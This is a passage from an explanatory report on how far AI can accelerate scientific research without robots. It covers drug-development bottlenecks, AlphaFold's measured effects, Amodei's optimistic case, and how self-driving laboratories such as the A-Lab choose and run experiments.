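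METR's newer findings do not settle the question either. Progress at Anthropic became almost twice as fast without faster growth in training computing power to explain it, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero. But the table shows that a doubling is possible at any elasticity of about 0.5 or more, so this speedup does not show whether progress could become ten times as fast. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

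The finding weakens one of Erdil and Barnett's arguments. They wrote in 2025 that automating much of the programming in research had not led to dramatic acceleration, and took this as a sign of strong bottlenecks.

The supply of chips is also growing very quickly, unlike the supply of most things that hold up laboratory work. In the calculation above, the limit on research effort rises in proportion to the supply of chips, so three times as many chips would raise the limit from fivefold to fifteenfold. If chips were scarce, AI progress would continue, but its speed would depend on how fast people can build chip factories, data centres and power stations.

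### From a theorem to lower costs

Better algorithms could let the same chips do more work. Training and running AI models consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For two tables with n rows and n columns, the method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs about n^2.25 operations for very large tables, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Decades of human work had reduced the exponent only to about 2.37.

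For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, n^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than n³. But the exponent describes how the work grows as tables get larger, not the constant factor, which can be enormous. If the new method's constant factor were 2,000 times that of the school method, it would be slower at this size. This is why programmers do not use the methods behind the old record.

The discovery couldn't save money until someone found a version with a small enough constant. That version would also have to limit rounding errors, because AI chips save time by using numbers with few digits. It would have to avoid moving too much data around the chip, which can take longer than the arithmetic. AI could do much of this work, and engineers could test the result on existing chips. But those chips contain circuits built for the ordinary method, so the full benefit might require new chips, which people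 would have to manufacture.

If all this succeeded and matrix multiplication became twice as fast in data centres where it takes 60% of computing time, the same work would take 30% less time. The five largest investors in AI infrastructure forecast spending of $755 billion for 2026, or about 2.6% of American GDP. If they needed 30% less equipment, they would save about 0.8% of GDP. In practice, they would probably buy the same equipment and do more computing with it, and the gain to everyone else would depend on what the extra computing was for.

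OpenAI followed the method with an AI-generated proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Researchers can still reduce the constant, but they cannot lower the exponent any further. It is rare to have proof that one kind of improvement has reached its limit.

Most of the other recent theorems do not lead as directly to savings, and they would not show up in GDP statistics anyway. Statisticians value most university research at what it costs, because nobody sells the results. When a calculation that once took a day of a physicist's time, at a cost of $500, can be done for $2.33, measured output will, if anything, fall at first.

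Any larger effect has to wait until somebody uses the result, which can take centuries. Leonhard Euler published the theorem behind RSA encryption in 1763. In 1977, when there were computers that could do the calculations, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used the theorem to design a way of protecting messages.

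## Results from sciences that depend on experiments

In most other sciences, people have to test ideas on real cells, materials or patients. How much this limits automated research without robots depends on how much of the work is physical and whether better thinking can reduce the amount of physical work.

### How much of the work is physical

Erdil and Barnett's Epoch AI essay examined 14 tasks of medical scientists, which give a rough idea of how much of their work needs only abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks does. The table groups all 14 by what they need, and its last column gives the sum of O\*NET's importance ratings for each group.

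| What the tasks need | Number of tasks | Examples | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only abstract reasoning | 6 | Writing articles and grant applications | 40% |
| Sustained independent work | 1 | Planning and directing studies | 8% |
| Thinking and laboratory work | 4 | Investigating the causes of a disease | 29% |
| Mainly hands | 3 | Preparing tissue samples, using microscopes | 23% |

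Physical work therefore makes up between 23% and 52% of the job. If those were shares of spending, the greatest possible speed-up in the model of a laboratory with a fixed budget would be between 4 and 19 times. This is only a rough guide, because an important task may take little time or money.

Erdil and Barnett also had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex use of a computer, and those that need someone to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work or sustained independent action. The labels are weak evidence, because the model assigned them from short job descriptions and not from watching researchers work. AI has also become much better at using computers since then, so the tasks that need physical presence now matter most.

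### Hands, instruments, materials and time

A lack of skilled workers, instruments or suitable materials can delay an experiment, and so can a process that takes a fixed time. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, faces all these delays. To find a protein's shape, researchers usually put its gene into a host organism, purify the protein it makes, crystallise it and fire X-rays at the crystals in a specialised facility. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) report that solving one structure takes months to years and may cost $100,000 or more.

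Materials can be the hardest part of an experiment. Many proteins, for example, do not dissolve or crystallise. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 streamlined every step of determining protein structures, yet fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up with a published structure.

Labs with more money can hire more technicians and buy more instruments and materials, although a technician takes time to train and a particle accelerator takes years to build. They still can't make cells divide faster, and cell cultures often take days or weeks. Animal experiments take months, and trials in people can take years. Engineers can use heat to age a paint or a battery faster, but they then have to show that the test predicts ordinary wear.

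### One drug from target to approval

Hill and Stein use saquinavir, the first of the HIV drugs called protease inhibitors, to explain how drug development works. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers showed that HIV could not produce infectious particles without an enzyme called protease. That made the enzyme a target, a molecule in the body or in a virus that a drug might act on. Structural biologists published its shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit the part of the enzyme that carries out its chemical reaction. Promising molecules go through animal tests, which show how the body absorbs a drug and what dose is toxic, and then trials in people. American regulators approved saquinavir in 1995.

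Development was so quick because regulators had introduced faster reviews for the epidemic. It usually takes 10 to 15 years. Clinical development, which involves people, reached a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). The work before that adds roughly four years.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* draws on almost 11,000 development programmes and puts the chance of getting from Phase I to approval at 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier. Drugs fail most often in Phase II, where 28% succeed. The other figures in the table assume that drugs fail equally often in Phase I and between Phase III and approval.

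| Stage | What it tests | Drugs that reach it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety, and how the body handles the drug | 100 |
| Phase II | Whether the drug seems to work in patients | 49 |
| Phase III | Benefits and side effects in larger groups | 14 |
| Approval | | 7 |

Counting the failures, estimates of the cost of each approved drug run from about $0.9 billion to $1.9 billion.

Suppose all thinking and design became instant. Nobody has measured exactly how much of the 14 years they take, so the next table uses several assumptions.

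| What becomes instant | Years from idea to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 1 |
| Half of the work before human trials | 12 | 1.2 |
| All the work before human trials | 10 | 1.4 |
| All of that, and a quarter of clinical development | 7.5 | 1.9 |

The third row overstates the speedup, because the early work includes experiments on cells and animals. The last row assumes that AI plans the trials, analyses their results and prepares the paperwork, but even then a drug would arrive less than twice as fast.

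The number of new drugs a year could rise much more than that. If researchers could tell in advance which drugs would work, the same 100 candidates would yield up to 100 approvals instead of seven, a 15-fold increase. Doubling the success rate in Phase II would double the number of approvals. Ten years of trials would delay the increase by ten years without making it smaller. For economic growth, the failure rate therefore matters more than the length of the trials, except where researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug.

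### What AlphaFold changed in the laboratory

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind released predictions for 365,000 proteins in July 2021 and for almost every known protein a year later. If predictions could replace experiments, structural biologists should have done fewer experiments or turned to proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicts badly.

Hill and Stein find little sign of either. Up to early 2024, laboratories added experimental structures to the public archive at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the structures from the end of that period were based on measurements taken after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. The rate may have held steady partly because AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers often want to know what shape it takes with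 a drug attached. AlphaFold also misplaces about a tenth of the amino acids whose positions it rates as very certain.

Predictions did make it easier to turn X-ray measurements into a structure, which researchers can do faster if they start from the known shape of a similar protein. Where no such protein was available, the share of new structures that used this method rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold, from just under half. Researchers still had to purify the protein and grow the crystals in the laboratory.

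Other studies report larger effects. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted the rise in structures. Mohnen and Gans compared 530,000 proteins and estimated that experimental work rose by 41% on proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts well.

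These results could be consistent with the flat total. One comes from comparing researchers who built on AlphaFold with those who didn't, and the other from comparing proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted well with those it predicted badly. If AlphaFold mainly shifted effort from some proteins to others, both comparisons could show a large gain while the total stayed the same. More productive laboratories may also have adopted AlphaFold sooner, although Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this.

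The clearest change is in what researchers study. Hill and Stein find that papers on proteins without an experimental structure increased by 16–25% relative to papers on other proteins, excluding papers that report structures. Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first experimental structures. Both findings can be true if a predicted shape is enough for researchers to start investigating what a protein does.

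The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer to be fertilised, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that three sperm proteins join to bind to Bouncer, and laboratory experiments confirmed this.

Hill and Stein have so far found no shift in early drug research towards proteins whose shapes were newly mapped. They looked at tests of whether potential drugs bind to particular proteins, but their estimate is imprecise, and companies never publish many of these tests. Hill and Stein suggest that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to start developing a drug. Researchers first have to establish what the protein does in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals.

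AlphaFold depended on decades of physical work. Laboratories have solved about 130,000 distinct protein structures since the 1970s, which at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion, and AlphaFold learned largely from this archive. Few other fields have a comparable one. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also expect AI tools to help some fields and stages of research far more than others, with data-rich biology among the more favourable cases. Mohnen and Gans add that AlphaFold draws experiments towards familiar proteins, which may leave its successors with less varied data to learn from.

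### Predicted materials

In materials science, a crystal can be predicted to be stable without anybody knowing how to make it or what to use it for. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and some contained scarce radioactive elements.

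The most striking figures on AI in materials research can't be used as evidence, though people still cite them. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with AI's help. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

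### Drugs that AI helped to design

As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs also reports a count of 117 drugs developed with AI that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II.

The best evidence on success rates comes from small companies. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) reports that 75% of these companies' AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase II, the two groups did equally well. The sample is small, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

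This pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing targets. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to reach the right part of the body, which helps in Phase I. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Most of the AI-enabled drugs in the sample act on targets that were already known, so their makers had no obvious advantage at that stage. If every company's Phase I success rate rose from about 49% to 75% and nothing else changed, about 10% of drugs would reach approval instead of 6.7%.

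Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, shows what better drug design can achieve. Talent500's *Takeda's AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* attributes the drug to AI-guided discovery. In a Phase III trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib, as Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026*. Both drugs block the same enzyme, so the advantage presumably comes from the molecule or the dose rather than from a new understanding of psoriasis. American regulators expect to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

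Rentosertib is a test of whether AI can also choose a drug's target. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to identify the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and its Phase III trial began in July 2026, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Only 4.5% of respiratory drugs that enter Phase I are approved, the lowest rate of any area in In Vivo's figures. A success would be encouraging, but one drug can't show that AI chooses targets better than people do.

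### Amodei's case for faster biology

The most detailed optimistic reply is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who trained as a biologist before he ran Anthropic, suggests that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. Benjamin Jones opens his paper on research bottlenecks with the same passage.

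Amodei accepts that intelligence alone has limits. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and ethics restrict what researchers may do to people, and nothing can break the laws of physics. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, perhaps by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. He also objects to treating AI as only a tool for analysing data. The AI he has in mind would do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing new methods, and would direct laboratory machines or people to do the physical work.

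His main argument is that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He puts them at about one a year and credits them with more than half of all progress. Most are methods for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill and not luck.
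- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
- Successful projects often had little money or support, so large budgets were not what had been missing.
- Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei concludes that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could compress 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

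The argument about tools is strong, because a better tool can make every later experiment cheaper or more informative. The evidence for the tenfold figure is weaker. Scientists who make one great discovery attract money and talented students, which also helps them make the next. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of thousands of unexplained observations, most of which led nowhere, though it looks obvious in hindsight. AlphaFold, which Amodei cites as proof that the approach can work, solved a problem that people had failed to solve for 50 years, yet the total number of experimental structures hardly changed.

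### Better-chosen experiments and simulation

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. A trial needs many patients to distinguish a weak effect from chance, but few to detect a strong one. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference in zasocitinib's results, 36.5% versus 13.9%, a trial needs about 72 patients in each group. If the drug had only half that advantage, the trial would need about 250 in each group.

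But trials also have to detect side effects. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, however well the drug works. Zasocitinib's two main Phase III trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 people, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. Better drugs can therefore shrink trials of effectiveness more than trials of safety.

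Choosing better drugs would save more than shrinking trials, because more than nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. Results from small companies suggest that AI has begun to help in Phase I. But most of the remaining drugs fail in Phase II, and the success rate there is unchanged, which is the main evidence against expecting a large gain soon.

Simulation might help if a computer could predict how a drug would affect a whole patient. AlphaFold shows that software can replace some measurements, but the shape of one protein is much simpler than a disease that involves thousands of them. A simulator would also need data to learn from. Semafor describes a new generation of drugs that came from brute-force analysis of massive datasets, and most such data have to come from experiments. AI could make each experiment more valuable by making far better use of the results, but somebody would still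 have to run it.

### More trials at once

Amodei also proposes dealing with slow trials by running many of them in parallel. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). At a success rate of 6.7%, roughly 1,200 drugs must enter trials to produce that many launches. Ten times as many launches at the same success rate would require about 12,000 drugs, with ten times as many patients and trial staff. If AI raised the success rate to 67%, the original 1,200 would be enough, but about five times as many drugs would reach Phase III, where trials are largest. Running more trials is therefore much more practical if AI also chooses better drugs.

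Patients for drug trials are already scarce. IQVIA lists slow enrolment among the main causes of delay in drug development, along with the length of trials and the gaps between them. Companies could recruit in more countries, and AI could help find suitable patients, but for a rare disease there may not be enough people to test many drugs at once.

For many diseases, the part of drug testing that nobody can shorten takes much less than ten years. Zasocitinib's trials measured skin clearance after 16 weeks, so three such trials in a row would take less than a year, plus any time needed to check for delayed side effects. Much of the rest is spent recruiting patients, preparing the next trial and waiting for decisions. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. The nine-month approval depended on unusual conditions: governments paid in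 advance, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus was so common that results came quickly. But it shows that people can run trials much faster without robots when the need is great enough.

Ordinary drug development slowed in 2025, as the gaps between trials grew by three months and the trials themselves took longer. Research outside companies faces similar delays. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months and argues that the real bottlenecks in biomedicine are physical, institutional and human. Fixing the institutional delays doesn't require robots, but faster thinking by AI won't remove them on its own. Drugs for ageing are harder to test quickly because their effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for a reliable early measure of ageing that would show within months whether a drug works, but researchers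 would need long studies to confirm that the measure predicts how long people live.

### People as the hands of AI

An AI system without a body can still run experiments by telling people what to do. Amodei compares this to the head of a laboratory directing graduate students. The comparison is good because many senior scientists run laboratories that work well while rarely touching the equipment.

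Having AI do the non-physical work would also free people for physical work they already know how to do. If medical scientists now spend between 23% and 52% of their time on physical tasks and AI took over everything else, the same people could do between two and four times as many experiments. Laboratories could then hire technicians, who need less training than scientists.

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, tried this division of labour in 2025. Its AI system, Robin, proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. Robin suggested that ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The drug had the intended effect on cells in a dish, but clinical trials would have to test whether it helps patients. The project shows that AI can direct several rounds of experiments,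 but one success isn't enough to estimate how often its suggestions fail.

People carry out experiments more slowly than an AI system can plan and analyse them. The system can analyse a result in minutes and choose the next experiment at night, when the laboratory is empty. Written instructions also leave out much of what an experienced technician knows, such as how a healthy culture looks, and small differences in handling can spoil a result without anyone noticing. A system that learns from thousands of experiments needs them all done in the same way, with every step recorded, which is tedious for a person and easier for a specialised machine.

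## How self-driving laboratories work

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, specialised machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. Ordinary laboratory automation lacks this feedback. For example, a machine that tests 10,000 compounds in a fixed order is automated but not self-driving, because the early results don't change what it tests later.

The idea is more than 40 years old. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a system from 1982 that separated mixtures of organic compounds, analysed the results, and adjusted the blend of solvents for the next attempt. This kind of experiment doesn't need a robot arm, because the blend can be changed by adjusting the pumps.

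### Why specialised machines are enough

Laboratory machines, like dishwashers, rely on people to arrange objects for them. Vials come in standard sizes and stand in known positions, so a machine can move to a fixed point instead of searching for an object. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) finds that most laboratory robots still follow scripts in fixed layouts and can do little to adapt or to recover from errors.

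Some systems move materials very little. RoboChem, which searches for the best conditions for light-driven reactions, pumps liquids through a reactor to an instrument that analyses the product. Another, ARES, grows nanotubes and measures them in a single fixed apparatus. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) points out that when an experiment consists of changing an instrument's settings, it may need only adaptive software and reliable controls.

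The drawback is that people have to find experiments that suit the machines. A system built for liquids in small vials can't test a turbine blade, however good its software is.

### One cycle, step by step

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its cycle in detail.

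| Step | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | None | People use a database of calculated structures to choose target compounds |
| Choose an experiment | None | Models trained on published recipes propose ingredients and a temperature |
| Prepare the sample | A dispenser weighs powders, a centrifuge mixes them with ethanol, and a pipette fills a crucible | Calculates how much ethanol to add |
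| Run the experiment | A robot arm puts the crucible in a furnace | Controls the heating |
| Measure the result | Another arm takes the cooled sample to be ground up and scanned with X-rays | Records the X-ray pattern |
| Interpret it | None | A neural network identifies the compounds in the sample and estimates their shares |
| Update the model | None | Adds the reactions it has identified to a database |
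| Choose again | None | Proposes new ingredients or another temperature |

Heating is the slow step. A furnace takes more than two hours to reach 300°C, then heats faster to the chosen temperature and stays there for four hours. But the four furnaces hold eight crucibles each, so the laboratory can heat 32 samples at once. One X-ray machine can keep up with the furnaces because it takes eight minutes per scan, or a little over four hours for all 32 samples.

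The cycle ends when the target compound makes up more than half of the product. If none of the recipes modeled on published ones achieves this, the software repeats one at a temperature 300°C lower to see which intermediate compounds form. It then looks for ingredients that avoid the unhelpful intermediates. It also skips any recipe that would lead to the same intermediates as one that has already failed, which can cut the number of recipes by up to 80%.

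### How software chooses an experiment

The A-Lab's rules are specific to reactions between powders. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian optimisation as the most widely used general method. The laboratory first runs a few experiments spread across the possible settings. A statistical model then predicts the result of every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its predictions are most certain for settings close to those already tested.

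The software also needs a rule for using these predictions to choose the next experiment. The most common rule is to pick the experiment with the highest expected improvement, as Frazier (2018) explains in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*. Expected improvement is the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero. Worse results count as zero because the laboratory can always go back to its best recipe.

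If predictions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula in *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) is

expected improvement = (m − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (m − b)/s

Here m is the predicted result, s is its standard deviation and b is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that the experiment beats b, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

Suppose the best yield so far is 68% and the laboratory can try one of two recipes.

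| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 70 | 65 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of beating 68 | 84% | 38% |
| Average gain if it does | 2.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Expected improvement | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |

The laboratory tries B, even though B will probably be worse than the recipe it already has. A will probably bring a small gain, but B has a reasonable chance of a large one, and a failure uses up only one experiment. The choice depends on how uncertain the prediction for B is. If its standard deviation were 8 instead of 10, B's expected improvement would be 1.9, and the laboratory would try A.

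The result then changes the next choice. If B yields 75%, A's expected improvement falls almost to zero, because A is very unlikely to beat 75%. If B yields 60%, the best result is still 68%, and A becomes the better choice.

Frazier notes that the method works best with fewer than 20 settings to adjust and suits problems where researchers can run at most a few hundred experiments. Expected improvement counts only the immediate benefit of the next experiment, so it can undervalue one that would mainly help researchers choose later experiments. The basic formula is designed for exact measurements, but researchers have developed versions for noisy ones.

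A more basic limitation is that the software needs a number to maximise. Chemists exploring unfamiliar reactions often can't supply one, because they don't know in advance which product would be interesting. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024) therefore used rules written by experts. In their main screening experiments, a reaction went forward only if two different instruments indicated a promising product.

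### The main designs

Self-driving laboratories differ mostly in how they move samples.

| Design | How samples move | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-handling line | Automated pipettes transfer liquids between standard plates | Tests on cells, proteins and possible drugs | Samples must be liquids that a pipette can handle |
| Flow reactor | Pumps push liquids through tubes | Reactions whose mixture or temperature changes often | Solids can block the tubes |
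| Fixed robot arms | Arms carry samples between nearby machines | Powders and thin films | Hard to rearrange for other work |
| Mobile robots | Robots drive between instruments | Laboratories with many existing instruments | Many connections that can fail |
| Cloud laboratory | Machines and technicians follow customers' instructions | Researchers without their own equipment | Hard for customers to see what went wrong |

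Ada, a compact robot-arm system at the University of British Columbia, makes and tests thin films for solar cells. According to *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions*, Ada mixes an ink, spins it into a film, heats the film, photographs it, and measures how it absorbs light and conducts electricity. Bayesian optimisation then selects the next film to make.

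Mobile robots come closest to replacing a person who walks around the laboratory. The University of Liverpool introduced one in 2020 that was about 1.75 metres tall, weighed 430 kg and could work for more than 21 hours on one charge, according to *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application*. It used lasers to find its way between eight purpose-built stations, then touched a reference cube at each one to work out its exact position. It could only do tasks that its developers had prepared for it.

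The later Liverpool system needed fewer changes to the laboratory. Dai and colleagues added motors to open the door of the machine that carries out the reactions, but did not physically modify the other instruments. Human researchers could use the same instruments whenever the robots didn't need them.

The system still took more than a year of development and debugging to become stable enough for the experiments. Dai and colleagues stress that every part has to be extremely reliable. If an experiment has ten steps and each works 96% of the time, all ten work only about two thirds of the time. At 99.9% per step, all ten work 99% of the time.

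Getting the machines to communicate is another large part of the job. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes laboratories whose instruments come from different makers and decades, with connections ranging from old serial ports to modern networks. Software also has to stop two experiments from using the same furnace or robot arm at once. The program AlabOS reserves all the equipment a task needs before the task starts, and OCTOPUS fits extra jobs into idle periods.

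Commercial equipment can cost more than $1 million, according to Tobias and Wahab. General-purpose robot arms start at around $10,000, and some pipetting machines that researchers build themselves cost a few hundred dollars. These options need much more programming and assembly, so AI that writes software well could make self-driving laboratories much cheaper to set up, even if people still assembled the equipment.

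A cloud laboratory spreads the cost over many customers, who send instructions as computer code. Tobias and Wahab estimate that subscriptions start at about $50,000 a month, while equipping a laboratory costs about $800,000, plus $80,000 a year for maintenance. On these figures, owning the equipment becomes cheaper after about a year and a half, not counting staff, rent and materials. Subscribing makes more sense for a short project or a group that can't run its own laboratory.

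Cloud laboratories also employ technicians for tasks that are too difficult or too rare to automate, and standardise their work as much as possible. An AI system could use such a laboratory without any new kind of robot.

### What language models add

Bayesian optimisation searches among possibilities that people have already defined. Language models can help define these possibilities by finding relevant reactions in the literature and proposing hypotheses. They can also turn a plan into commands for the machines. Chemists had earlier developed a format called XDL that lets machines carry out published procedures, but *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) reports that connecting the instruments, procedures and data for each kind of chemistry still takes a lot of engineering.

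*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* presented Coscientist in 2023, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 for this work. The system broke a goal into steps, looked up the instructions for laboratory equipment and wrote the code to run it. People still had to help carry out the experiments, according to *Materials science in the era of large language models*. ORGANA, a later system, lets researchers explain what they want in conversation, then plans the robot's tasks and reports the results.

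Giving language models access to reliable tools can reduce the mistakes they make about chemistry. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that human judges rated the accuracy of GPT-4 at 4.79 out of 10 and that of ChemCrow, which combines a language model with chemical software, at 9.24. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

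More knowledge of chemistry doesn't give a language model information about what is happening on the bench. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia report that language models have trouble connecting instructions to the physical situation and keeping track of context. A well-written command to add acid to vial 12 could be dangerous if the vial still holds the previous sample. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

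Cameras and sensors can catch some of these errors. Lee and colleagues describe a vision system that detects when a pipetting robot has a missing tip or the wrong amount of liquid, and lets the robot stop and try again. Such checks work for faults somebody has anticipated, so a person still has to deal with unfamiliar ones.

### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have adapted the levels used for self-driving cars to describe how much a laboratory does by itself. Tobias and Wahab present this version:

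| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Assisted operation | Machines help with single tasks, such as pipetting |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Software also does some of the thinking, such as writing a protocol |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The system completes whole cycles and needs people only when something unusual happens |
| 4. High autonomy | It also revises the hypotheses that people gave it |
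| 5. Full autonomy | People set only broad research goals |

Autonomy levels are hard to compare between papers. Tobias and Wahab place the A-Lab at Level 4 and write that no laboratory has reached Level 5, while *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) cites the A-Lab as an example of Level 5. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) puts cloud laboratories at Level 3 even when people choose every experiment.

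Another scale, from *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science*, rates hardware and software separately from 0 to 3. The highest software rating requires the computer to decide what range of possibilities to explore, as well as which experiments to run. The highest hardware rating still allows people to restock, reset and maintain the machines. This scale is more useful for judging research without robots because it shows which part of the work has been automated. FutureHouse's Robin, for example, would score high on software and zero on hardware, since people did its laboratory work.

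Fox and Martens argue that a dependable Level 2 system may be worth more to a shared laboratory than a fragile Level 4 prototype. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* considers full autonomy too risky for large national facilities, where failures are expensive and every visiting team brings a different experiment. Most automation used to develop biological manufacturing processes is still at Levels 1 and 2, according to The Medicine Maker's *AI and the Future of Bioprocess Labs*.

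### The jobs people keep

Self-driving laboratories still need people to load the machines and clean up. At the A-Lab, people fill the bottles of powder, supply vials and crucibles, and wash the sample holders when the clean ones run out. They can refill the powders without stopping the laboratory, so refilling need not hold up every experiment. If loading and cleaning took an hour a day, one technician could look after about eight such laboratories.

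People also repair the equipment. Over a year and a half, the A-Lab's stations had an average fault rate of about 3.9%, and staff could fix the affected station while the others kept working. Fox and Martens point out that experienced technicians routinely deal with blocked tubes, unexpected solids and contamination that can make an automated system fail. Contamination is a particular problem in biology, where machines may have to open the same cultures repeatedly over several weeks.

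Unusual samples need people too, and developers often avoid them. Szymanski and colleagues excluded targets that contained radioactive or particularly toxic elements or would react with air. At Liverpool, one reaction produced an unexpected molecule with the same weight as the intended one. The software could not tell the two apart, and chemists had to examine the data themselves and analyse a crystal to identify the molecule.

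Safety is the job people may be most reluctant to give up. Tobias and Wahab want a responsible person to approve every experimental plan and all the code, and want systems to prevent later changes. This is hard to reconcile with a laboratory that changes its plans after each result. If a person had to approve every new experiment, the machines would often be idle at night. People could instead approve a range of ingredients, quantities and temperatures in advance, but they would have to be confident that every combination within that range was safe.

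## What self-driving laboratories have achieved

Self-driving laboratories have run hundreds or thousands of experiments with little human help. Most searched for better versions of something people had already chosen to study. Machines can clearly do the manual work in some kinds of chemistry and biology, but it is much less clear how much this speeds up a whole field.

### Adam and the Liverpool robot

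In 2009, researchers at Aberystwyth University and the University of Cambridge reported that a machine called Adam had formed and tested scientific hypotheses about yeast. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions took place in yeast cells, but not which genes coded for the enzymes responsible. Adam's software used a model of yeast metabolism to suggest candidate genes. Its lab equipment then grew strains that lacked a suspected gene, gave them various nutrients and measured their growth.

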